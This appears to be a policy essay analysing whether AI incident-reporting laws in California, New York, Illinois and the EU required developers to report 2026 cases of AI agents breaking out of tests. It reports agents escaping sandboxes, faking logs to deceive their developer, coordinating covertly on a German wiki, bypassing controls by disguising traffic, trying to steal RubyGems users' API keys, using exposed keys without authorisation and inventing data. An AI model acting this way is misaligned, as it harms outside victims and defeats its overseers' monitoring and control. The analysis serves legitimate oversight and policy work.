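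The risk condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accept that the ability to hack autonomously makes a model's actions potentially more harmful, but point out that most improvements in AI models do the same. They consider a breach that causes limited financial harm and no injuries far less serious than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

A reasonable counterargument is that SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control as ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and the models did both in one episode. A developer that had believed its sandbox would contain them and its monitoring would work now had good reason to raise its estimate of the danger.

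Even if everyone accepted that, they could still disagree about whether the risk had "materially increased". Suppose OpenAI had put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by its models at 0.1%, and the breach led it to raise the estimate to 0.3%. The risk has tripled, which sounds material, but it has risen by only 0.2 percentage points, which may not. The definition doesn't specify which comparison to use, or what baseline to measure the increase from. The breach may have revealed a danger that had existed for months, in which case it changed OpenAI's knowledge of the risk more than the risk itself.

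A developer's own capability tiers could affect which incidents it must report. If OpenAI had rated the models from the breach as Critical in cybersecurity, it would have struggled to claim that their escape demonstrated no material increase in catastrophic risk. That claim is easier to defend for models rated High. A company that decides both the capability tier and the incident label can therefore make the incident label easier to defend by choosing the lower tier, although nothing public suggests that OpenAI rated its models with this in mind.

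### California's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The article doesn't quote him on which condition the breach failed to meet.

Snow was plainly right about the harm categories. His answer on the deception category was defensible because of the risk condition, but he gave it before METR published its finding about the faked logs. The office may have had private information from OpenAI, but if it didn't, it was judging whether the models had deceived their developer without some of the best evidence.

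His answer may not be final either. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the hack. If Bonta read the deception category more broadly, the next dispute would be about when OpenAI "discovered" the incident, because the 15-day deadline starts at discovery. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July is one possible starting point. OpenAI has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but that isn't the same as discovering an attack on another company.

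Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the law, but when a year passes without a report, legislators can't easily tell whether there were no critical incidents or some went unreported.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

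The EU AI Act, by contrast, lists harms and does not require deception or a catastrophe. Article 3(49), as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms. An agent is a system built on a model, so the breach probably counts as an incident or malfunction of an AI system. It is harder to determine whether the breach led to one of the listed harms.

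| Harm in the definition | What is known about the breach | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to a person's health | No known injuries | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets, stopped the attack itself | Probably not |
| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Unclear whether the models took customer data | Possibly |
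| Serious harm to property or the environment | A break-in with limited financial harm | Possibly |

The fundamental-rights item could apply if the models copied personal data from Hugging Face. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a lawyer could argue that the copying infringed obligations meant to protect it. The quoted definition doesn't specify whose obligations count. The property item depends on whether a compromised server or database counts as harmed property and on how much harm is "serious". DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which the industry has criticised.

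Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Act requires developers to report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines. It allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the code in full.

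The five-day deadline shows that the code is meant to cover cyberattacks. But the Act's list of harms doesn't include cybersecurity breaches, and a voluntary code can't add to that list. A developer could therefore argue that it has to report a break-in only if the break-in also causes a harm on the list, and that the five-day deadline applies only in those cases.

The code also has a milder category that the Act lacks, the near miss, which is an event that could have caused a serious incident but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, near misses can also require signatories to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. Signatories don't have to report near misses as serious incidents. One that labelled the Hugging Face breach a near miss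 would have internal work to do but no incident report to file, so in a doubtful case the label might be convenient as well as honest.

### Whether EU law covers unreleased models

The larger dispute in the EU is whether the reporting duty covers tests of unreleased models. Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank CEP, argues that the breach is likely not covered. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, while the Article 55 duties apply to providers of models already on the market. According to TNW, OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model that it never released.

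The definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, supports Küsters's position because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If an unreleased model isn't legally a general-purpose model, it can't be one with systemic risk either.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. They argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

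The Act's text offers some support for requiring developers to report incidents that happen before a model's release. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act, under which the reporting duty arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Lawmakers would not have needed to mention development if they had wanted to cover only released models in ordinary use. But a recital helps courts interpret a law and can't create a duty by itself. "Development" could also refer to further work on a model that is already on sale.

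The exemption for testing doesn't cover testing in the real world, and lawyers are unsure how that applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test, according to MLex (2026). If the answer depends on what the developer planned, OpenAI was running a laboratory test and the exemption applies. If it depends on the effects, the test became a real-world one when the models reached Hugging Face. The second reading seems fairer to outsiders, who bear the damage whatever the developer planned, but under it a developer could lose the exemption halfway through a test because of an accident it had tried to prevent.

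GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, a model that the Act already covered helped cause the incident, and the objection about unreleased models is much weaker. The unreleased model might even count as a version of a released one under the Commission's definition of a model if the two shared a large pre-training run, which an outsider would have to ask OpenAI to confirm.

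The case for a duty to report looks stronger in the EU than in California, because EU law requires neither deception nor a billion-dollar risk, but the duty is still far from certain. It would be harder to argue that the Act covers a breach that involved only an unreleased model built on its own pre-training run.

### What OpenAI's notice to the EU shows

Commission officials told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar break-ins, had informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission would consider whether to follow up more formally.

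Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the same briefings as voluntary. This appears to conflict with Bastians and Herbosch, but "voluntarily" is the newspaper's word and isn't in the official's quoted remarks. A company can also choose to brief officials early about an incident that it must later report formally. The duty to report already applied when these developers gave the briefings, even though the Commission couldn't yet fine them.

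OpenAI's decision to notify the Commission is therefore weak evidence about what the law required. The company may have believed it had a duty, or it may have wanted officials to hear the news from OpenAI first. The code makes it less risky to report when in doubt, because it recognises that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has taken the same position, according to act legal. The Commission had also published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, so OpenAI had a standard form available for a formal report.

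OpenAI may have notified the Commission within the code's five-day deadline. It did so before its own announcement on 21 July, which was in time if the five days started no earlier than Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. An earlier start would make the notice harder to defend, and the exact date on which OpenAI connected the attack to its test isn't public.

### Having to know before reporting

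Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the state laws for putting the steps in the wrong order. Lawmakers require incident reports because developers know much more than governments about what their models do. Yet under the deception category, a developer must report only if a model has deceived it in a way that demonstrates increased risk. Officials often can't judge the deception or the risk without the details that a report could provide.

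On 21 July, for example, outsiders didn't know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives OpenAI had given the models, or how hard the attack was to stop. These details affect whether the law requires a report. An escape from a badly built sandbox is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than an escape from a strong one. If OpenAI had pushed the models to win by any means, their behaviour is also weaker evidence of what models will do in ordinary use.

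The evidence about faked logs, which bears on one condition of the legal test, became public only because OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. OpenAI, which could have refused, limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

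A defender of SB 53 could reply that the developer has to judge the conditions and has the logs, which is a fair answer when the developer has looked at them. But a developer can know as little as the state for a long time. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the models' coordination, and staff found it roughly two months later through an unrelated outage.

California lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so the first report doesn't have to be complete, but this helps only after the developer has decided that the event qualifies. The "reasonable belief" wording in New York and Illinois should help when the facts are uncertain, for example when a log looks false but staff can't yet prove it. It will help less when the facts are clear but the law's wording is ambiguous, because the developer must still reasonably believe that the event "demonstrates" materially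 increased risk.

The harm categories cover events that the government would probably hear about without a report, such as an AI model killing more than 50 people or causing a billion dollars of damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports limited to such events would add little to what officials already know. Officials could still learn from a report that an AI model was the cause, which might not be obvious from the damage, but they would learn it too late to prevent the harm.

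Even a required report might not have revealed much in this case. California's form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could complete the form without explaining how the sandbox failed.

Large frontier developers send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and a careful developer might discuss a breach like this one in them. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess risk less thoroughly, or not at all, if a duty to share information depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

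### The case for a narrow definition

The Office of Emergency Services defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This describes the statute accurately. Officials have to apply the definition lawmakers wrote, and they couldn't have classified a breach as a critical safety incident just because it alarmed the public.

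There are also good reasons to keep the definition narrow. AI models often misbehave in tests. METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. If a developer ran a million tasks a month and its models misled it in one of every thousand, a rule that covered all deception would require it to file a thousand reports a month. The risk condition excludes most of these cases. The exception for evaluations also protects developers that deliberately test for deception. They might run fewer of these tests if they had to report to the state each time a model deceived them.

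These are good arguments against requiring developers to report every deceptive act, but they don't justify leaving out a break-in at another company. Such a break-in has an identifiable victim and is much rarer than cheating on a test. Arnold and Llerena add that lawmakers can define incidents broadly when the report is so short. If California had required reports of the break-ins at outside organisations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026, the office would probably have had only a few reports to read.

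## How developers described and reported incidents in 2026

In at least six cases that became public in 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, AI agents broke into or misused other organisations' systems. Hugging Face had already announced the breach when OpenAI traced it to its own test, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret. In the other five cases, the developers had more choice about what to call the event and whom to tell.

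### Five incidents and who disclosed them

Outside researchers uncovered two of the five incidents. One involved DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that from May 2026, OpenAI agents working on timed web-research tasks used the wiki as a message board to swap answers and ways to escape their sandboxes. Two researchers noticed the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity, and published their findings with two colleagues on 4 September. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color.

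A week later, three of the four researchers described another case in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). They traced more than 2,000 packages that agents had uploaded over two days in May to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The agents used the packages to fetch pages from UK local government websites. RubyGems stopped registering new users for four days to contain the uploads.

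*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Anthropic's Claude models got into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*.

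| Incident | When the developer found it | Who disclosed it | How the developer described it | Which authority it told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Weeks before September, according to Reuters; possibly 21 June | Outside researchers, 4 September | Misalignment, which it had treated "largely as a research question" | Possibly the European Commission, by 7 September |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Not known; the researchers notified it | Outside researchers, 11 September | Agents doing "benign tasks" and retrieving public information | No formal EU report as of 18 September, though the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI |
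| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | About a month before it told the government | OpenAI, to the Australian government | A case in which it should have shared early findings sooner | Australian government, after about a month, by email to a general public inbox |
| Three evaluation breaches (Anthropic) | Before 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Closer to evaluation-harness and operational failures than to alignment failures | European Commission, before the public announcement |
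| Three companies hacked (Google) | Nearly two months before it told the public | Google, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment | No public description until then | Fischer and Presta name none |

Reporting deadlines depend most on when developers found the incidents, and those dates are the least certain part of the table. SiliconANGLE reported that someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the German wiki the way a person would on 21 June, and that the editing stopped the next day. The visitor may not have understood the posts, but if they did, someone at OpenAI had known about them for 75 days when the researchers published. ABC Color dates the activity to as late as 2 July, which makes it less likely that an OpenAI employee shut it down in June.

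### Whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU

Reuters and Euractiv disagree about whether OpenAI filed an EU incident report on the wiki. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered reporters' questions about the case. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* took his answer to mean that OpenAI had reported the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki.

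Regnier's quoted words are consistent with both accounts. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission was "fully aware of the incident" and had "indeed received an incident report". ABC Color's version of the quotation adds that the report came from OpenAI. Neither quotation specifies which incident the report covered, and OpenAI had already told the Commission about Hugging Face.

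The context favours Reuters's account, because Regnier was answering a question about the wiki and added that officials were looking into the report. Euractiv's article came later and included a Commission spokesperson's answer about RubyGems, but it quotes nobody for its claim about the wiki. The question remains unresolved, though the Commission could settle it by stating what the report covered and when it arrived.

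Even if Reuters is right, the report's arrival date would matter because, as TNW points out, it determines whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Regnier declined to give the date. If the wiki counted as serious harm to property, the EU's code of practice allowed OpenAI 15 days to report it. That period ended on 6 July if OpenAI became aware of the wiki on 21 June, or on 4 September, the day the researchers published, if it became aware on 20 August. If the harm wasn't serious, there was no deadline.

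### "Largely as a research question"

After the wiki became public, OpenAI said that it had historically treated misalignment as a matter for research publications. The Hugging Face breach had compromised both companies' security, so OpenAI handled it through the ordinary process for security incidents. OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research.

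No AI law has a category for research questions, but classifying an event as one internally can affect whether anyone applies the law to it. Security teams are used to deadlines for reporting incidents, while a research team may collect examples for a paper without asking whether a statute covers them. An event could then go unreported even though nobody had decided that the law did not cover it.

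The facts partly support OpenAI's description, since the wiki was almost unused and a moderator was able to delete posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the wiki incident differs from the Hugging Face one, and argues that it does not fit cleanly into any of the code of practice's categories.

However, some agents also tried to exploit flaws in the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, classifies the event as harm to property. This adds little support for Olejnik's view, because the monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert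 Coordination* (2026), is AI-generated and dates the event to 2024.

The contents of the posts may matter more under California's law than the damage to the site. Agents shared a trick that made blocked web requests look like traffic to a legitimate Microsoft address. An agent that used it would have deceptively bypassed OpenAI's own controls, which is part of California's deception category. The category also requires that the agents ran on a frontier model and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it didn't demonstrate such a risk, but calling the episode a "research question" doesn't address either requirement.

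### "Benign tasks"

OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It had asked them to fill in spreadsheets and write reports, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. The statement is accurate about the agents' goal, since the pages they collected included public council calendars.

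It leaves out the methods. Kitts and colleagues found that agents had got around RubyGems' email checks to open many accounts. The agents also ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for new packages. Most seriously, they tried to use a previously unreported flaw to steal users' API keys, the codes that let people publish packages under their own accounts. According to Euractiv, OpenAI responded that it couldn't confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

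The RubyGems team agreed that the method could have worked under narrow conditions, such as a user logging in within an hour of the attack. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the team found no evidence that anyone had succeeded. The researchers, who had only the public packages to work from, couldn't rule out that someone had. OpenAI has the models' recorded reasoning, which could show what the agents were trying to do.

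Other outsiders used different terms. In May, a member of the RubyGems security team called the uploads a "major malicious attack". Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs RubyGems, described a spam campaign and couldn't confirm that automated agents were behind it, according to Infobae's *La IA vuelve a atacar* (2026). OpenAI has since confirmed whose agents they were, but its statement did not settle how serious their conduct was.

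The word "benign" has no legal effect, because classification under California and EU law doesn't depend on whether an agent's task was harmless. Whether the attempted theft of keys succeeded matters most, but OpenAI's statement is least informative about this. If the agents had stolen many keys and published code under other people's names, the case for serious harm to property would be much stronger. A failed attempt looks more like a near miss, which the EU code doesn't require signatories to report.

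### Failures of the test or of the model

Anthropic attributed its three breaches mainly to operational mistakes and to the evaluation harness, which is the software that runs a test. An alignment failure, by contrast, would mean the model had acted against its developer's intentions.

Anthropic's description has some support. Engadget reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all blamed escapes on a misconfiguration by Irregular, the security company that was running tests with them. If testers instruct a model to hack a target but mistakenly leave an internet connection open, the model could reach a real company while following their instructions.

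The EU definition covers a harmful "incident or malfunction" whether the model or the test setup was at fault. In California the cause could matter, because a model that follows its instructions in a badly configured test hasn't deceived its developer. Anthropic's description, if correct, would therefore take the breaches outside the deception category. That outcome suits Anthropic, but this isn't evidence that the description is false.

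Both kinds of failure could also have occurred together. A better-aligned model might have noticed that it had reached a real organisation and stopped. Fischer and Presta describe Anthropic's report on the breaches as comprehensive, but the company produced it itself, whereas outside researchers examined the logs from Hugging Face. To check Anthropic's description, an investigator would want to know what the models were told about their targets and whether any model recognised that its target was real.

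### Late notice to Australia and silence from Google

When explaining the Medicare delay, OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. That admission doesn't depend on what the company called the breach.

If a similar event qualified as a critical safety incident, waiting would matter most in New York and Illinois, because their "reasonable belief" wording could start the deadline before an investigation ended. Emailing a general public inbox is a poor way to warn a government. It suggests that nobody had decided in advance whom to contact, rather than that anyone was trying to hide the breach.

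Google did not publicly label the hacks for nearly two months. It may have classified them as minor, been waiting for the outside laboratory's findings, or hoped nobody would ask. It disclosed them in response to a newspaper's question, which is consistent with all three explanations. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months late.

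### The unfiled RubyGems report

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident, which Euractiv said seemed to be the most serious of the company's known incidents. Euractiv inferred from this that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" relatively narrowly.

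The inference is reasonable, but it rests on very few cases. If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, which caused less obvious damage than the RubyGems uploads, a narrow reading would not explain the missing RubyGems report well. OpenAI's internal process might also have produced the pattern. If only the security team sent reports to regulators, the Commission would receive a report on Hugging Face but not on a case filed under research, even if no lawyer had adopted a narrow reading.

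Whether OpenAI missed a deadline also depends on when it learned about RubyGems. If it first heard from the researchers on 11 September, the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have passed on 16 September. But the 15-day deadline for serious harm to property would have run until 26 September, more than a week after Euractiv's article. The spokesperson's answer shows that OpenAI hadn't filed a report by the time of the article, but not whether it was late. Euractiv's opening sentence suggests that OpenAI had broken the rules, although the article later says the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

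The Commission had already warned developers on 7 September, when Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. His warning was mainly about the quality of reports. It didn't explain which events require one, so it would have been little help to a developer unsure about a case like RubyGems.

### The AI Office's inquiry

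On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reported that the AI Office had asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's three breaches. The summary did not name the wiki or RubyGems incidents.

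Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin. She said they covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. These subjects match the safety requests that the AI Office sent on 29 August, so in October she was probably giving more detail about those requests rather than announcing a new step.

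Mondaq describes a request for information as a tool that comes before formal proceedings, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that it doesn't establish a breach. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

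The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer, even if the company disputes that the Hugging Face breach was a "serious incident". It can also demand documents that show whether a developer has met its duties for models with systemic risk. These would seem to include a written analysis of why an event did or didn't have to be reported.

If the companies argue that the Act doesn't cover tests of unreleased models, the Commission seems likely to reject that argument, since Virkkunen has said, according to Arab 48, that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Fischer and Presta write that the Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though the guidance isn't binding. When they reviewed the inquiry on 30 November, it was still unclear whether OpenAI had been required to report on Hugging Face, and they described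 no finding against either company.

### OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the day after the wiki report. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports of misbehaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", because it had often waited to collect several cases or added them to a new model's system card.

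Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a possible case of unexpected model behaviour. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. They place each case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

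| Track | Cases it covers | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify third parties | No fixed date |

OpenAI's tracks depend on how much investigation a case needs, so they don't correspond to the legal categories. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slowest track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The cases most likely to harm outsiders may therefore have no publication target. This is partly justified, because publishing details of a breach before the victim has fixed it could help other attackers. But OpenAI could still have set a separate target for telling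 the victim privately.

A developer also cannot use these targets in place of legal deadlines. Suppose an employee flags a case on Monday 5 October and it goes on the 12-day track. Counting from that day, OpenAI would aim to publish by 21 October. If the case were also a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, the report to the AI Office would be due by 10 October. The framework would be a better source of legal reports if the first reviewer also had to record whether any reporting law might apply.

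OpenAI's staff decide whether to investigate a case and whether to publish it. The person who flags a case can ask for disclosure but can't require it, and ITPro mentions no outside reviewer. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express. Until it does, outsiders will see the cases the company chooses to publish and won't know how many it rejected.

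The first six reports contain embarrassing material. In one case, a model searched for exposed API keys and used them without authorisation to look for a company's earnings figures. When that failed, it made the figures up. In another, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it could ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. It warned that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs.

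The exposed-keys case also shows how broad the misalignment label is. If a person had used someone else's keys in this way, a security team would probably have called it unauthorised access. Developers can describe the same event as misalignment in a research report or as a breach in a security report, but only calling it a breach is likely to make someone check a legal deadline.

### Evidence for and against a strategic motive

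The most direct evidence of a strategic motive is Reuters' reporting, cited in Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, that OpenAI executives chose to keep quiet about the wiki during the fallout from Hugging Face. Some employees who wanted to investigate closely reportedly met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks, and that its acknowledgement renewed questions about the company's transparency.

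If Reuters is right, OpenAI wanted to avoid publicity, but this doesn't show that it chose a label to avoid a legal duty. Reports under the EU code go to officials, so a company can stay silent in public and still file on time. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for silence. It launched Astra on 3 September, the day before the researchers published, and advertised it as the world's most aligned model.

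Ignorance better explains some of the missing reports. Stan (2026) emphasises in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that outside researchers, not a monitoring system, discovered the wiki. No public evidence shows that OpenAI knew about its agents' role at RubyGems before the researchers contacted it, although the agents had put "oai" in the names of hundreds of packages. But ignorance can't explain why OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki in the weeks after it found out. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse if a company had reasons to investigate and didn't.

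OpenAI's account of the Medicare case is consistent with slow investigation. Unclear law could explain decisions in all five cases. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout has clearly met the incident definition in the state laws, and lawyers still disagree about the EU's definition, so a company that filed no report might have read the law correctly.

Developers have also disclosed more than the law clearly required. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before their July announcements, and Hennis argues that OpenAI may have filed a report it wasn't required to file. A company that always chose the mildest label would be unlikely to do this. However, a developer that discloses voluntarily can choose which facts to include, and the AI Office wanted more information than OpenAI and Anthropic offered.

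The evidence makes it plausible that the developer in the wiki case wanted to avoid bad publicity, but it doesn't establish that any of the three developers chose a label to escape a reporting duty.

### Records that would reveal intent

A company's choice of label was strategic if it would have chosen a different one had no duty depended on it. Dated internal records could show whether this was the case, since a choice made because of the duty should leave different records from one made for other reasons. Public statements can't show this, because a company usually writes them after it has made the decision.

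| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Strategic labelling | Staff first call the event serious or reportable, then choose a milder label after someone raises the duty, without any new facts |
| Ignorance | No alert, message or investigation before outsiders report the event |
| Slow investigation | Steady work on specific factual questions, followed by a prompt decision once staff have answers |
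| Unclear law | A legal analysis with arguments on both sides, and the same reading in cases where it was inconvenient |
| Disclosure beyond the law | A written conclusion that no duty applies, made before the company decides to report anyway |

The most useful document would be a classification memo that records what staff knew, which definition they applied and why the event did or didn't meet it. Investigators would also need the earlier drafts, because a final memo can present a strategic decision as an honest one. If the drafts show that the label changed from "serious incident" to "research finding" an hour after a meeting about publicity, the developer would find it much harder to present the decision as honest.

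An unfiled report is much weaker evidence of strategic labelling than the suspicious change of draft. Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% belief that a company labelled an event strategically, and that 90% of strategic companies would leave such an event unreported, but so would 80% of honest ones, because the law is unclear. Learning that the company filed nothing raises the investigator's belief only to about 33%. If the change of draft would turn up at 40% of strategic companies and 4% of honest ones, finding it instead would raise the belief from 30% to about 81%. These percentages are illustrative, but the usefulness of any piece of evidence depends on the ratio between how often it occurs at strategic companies and how often it occurs at honest ones.

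Even a suspicious draft can have an innocent cause, such as a lawyer correcting an engineer who had misunderstood the statute. Investigators should therefore compare many events, including those the company never reported. If its engineers rated two break-ins as equally severe, but its lawyers used the word "serious" only for the one the company had no duty to report, the difference would need an explanation. If the lawyers read the term narrowly in both cases, that would suggest they were applying their view of the law, even if that view was wrong.

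Some of these records may already be safe from deletion. The Next Web reports that 15 American states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face hack be preserved. If OpenAI's staff discussed the wiki while responding to the hack, as Reuters' account implies, the same files may show how they classified both.

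## How to design triggers that are harder to game

Internal records help an investigator only after something has gone wrong, and only if the records still exist. Lawmakers can also change the trigger so that a developer gains less from a convenient label and someone else has a better chance of correcting it.

In September 2026, GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* made seven recommendations. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues followed in November and focuses more on the choices California faces in implementing SB 53, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, than on amendments. On 16 November, a California agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom had ordered in September. Its recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency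 shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

None of GovAI's seven recommendations appears to be fully in force in the EU or the three states. California has enacted two related measures, according to Random Lengths News. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to use these bodies, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out.

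| GovAI's recommendation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report near misses | Not law. Signatories of the EU code must consider near misses but don't have to report them |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Partly law. SB 53 can apply to internal use, but only if the event meets its narrow definition. Lawyers disagree about unreleased models in the EU |
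| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Not law |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Not law |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Not law for events that developers rule out |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Not law, though California keeps reports confidential |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Partly law. The EU requires reports on possible corrective measures but not routine sharing of lessons |

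California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Federal law is less likely to change soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump prefers self-policing, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports.

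The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a particularly detailed federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised it and that Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. The details below come from the July text.

### Measuring more than one thing

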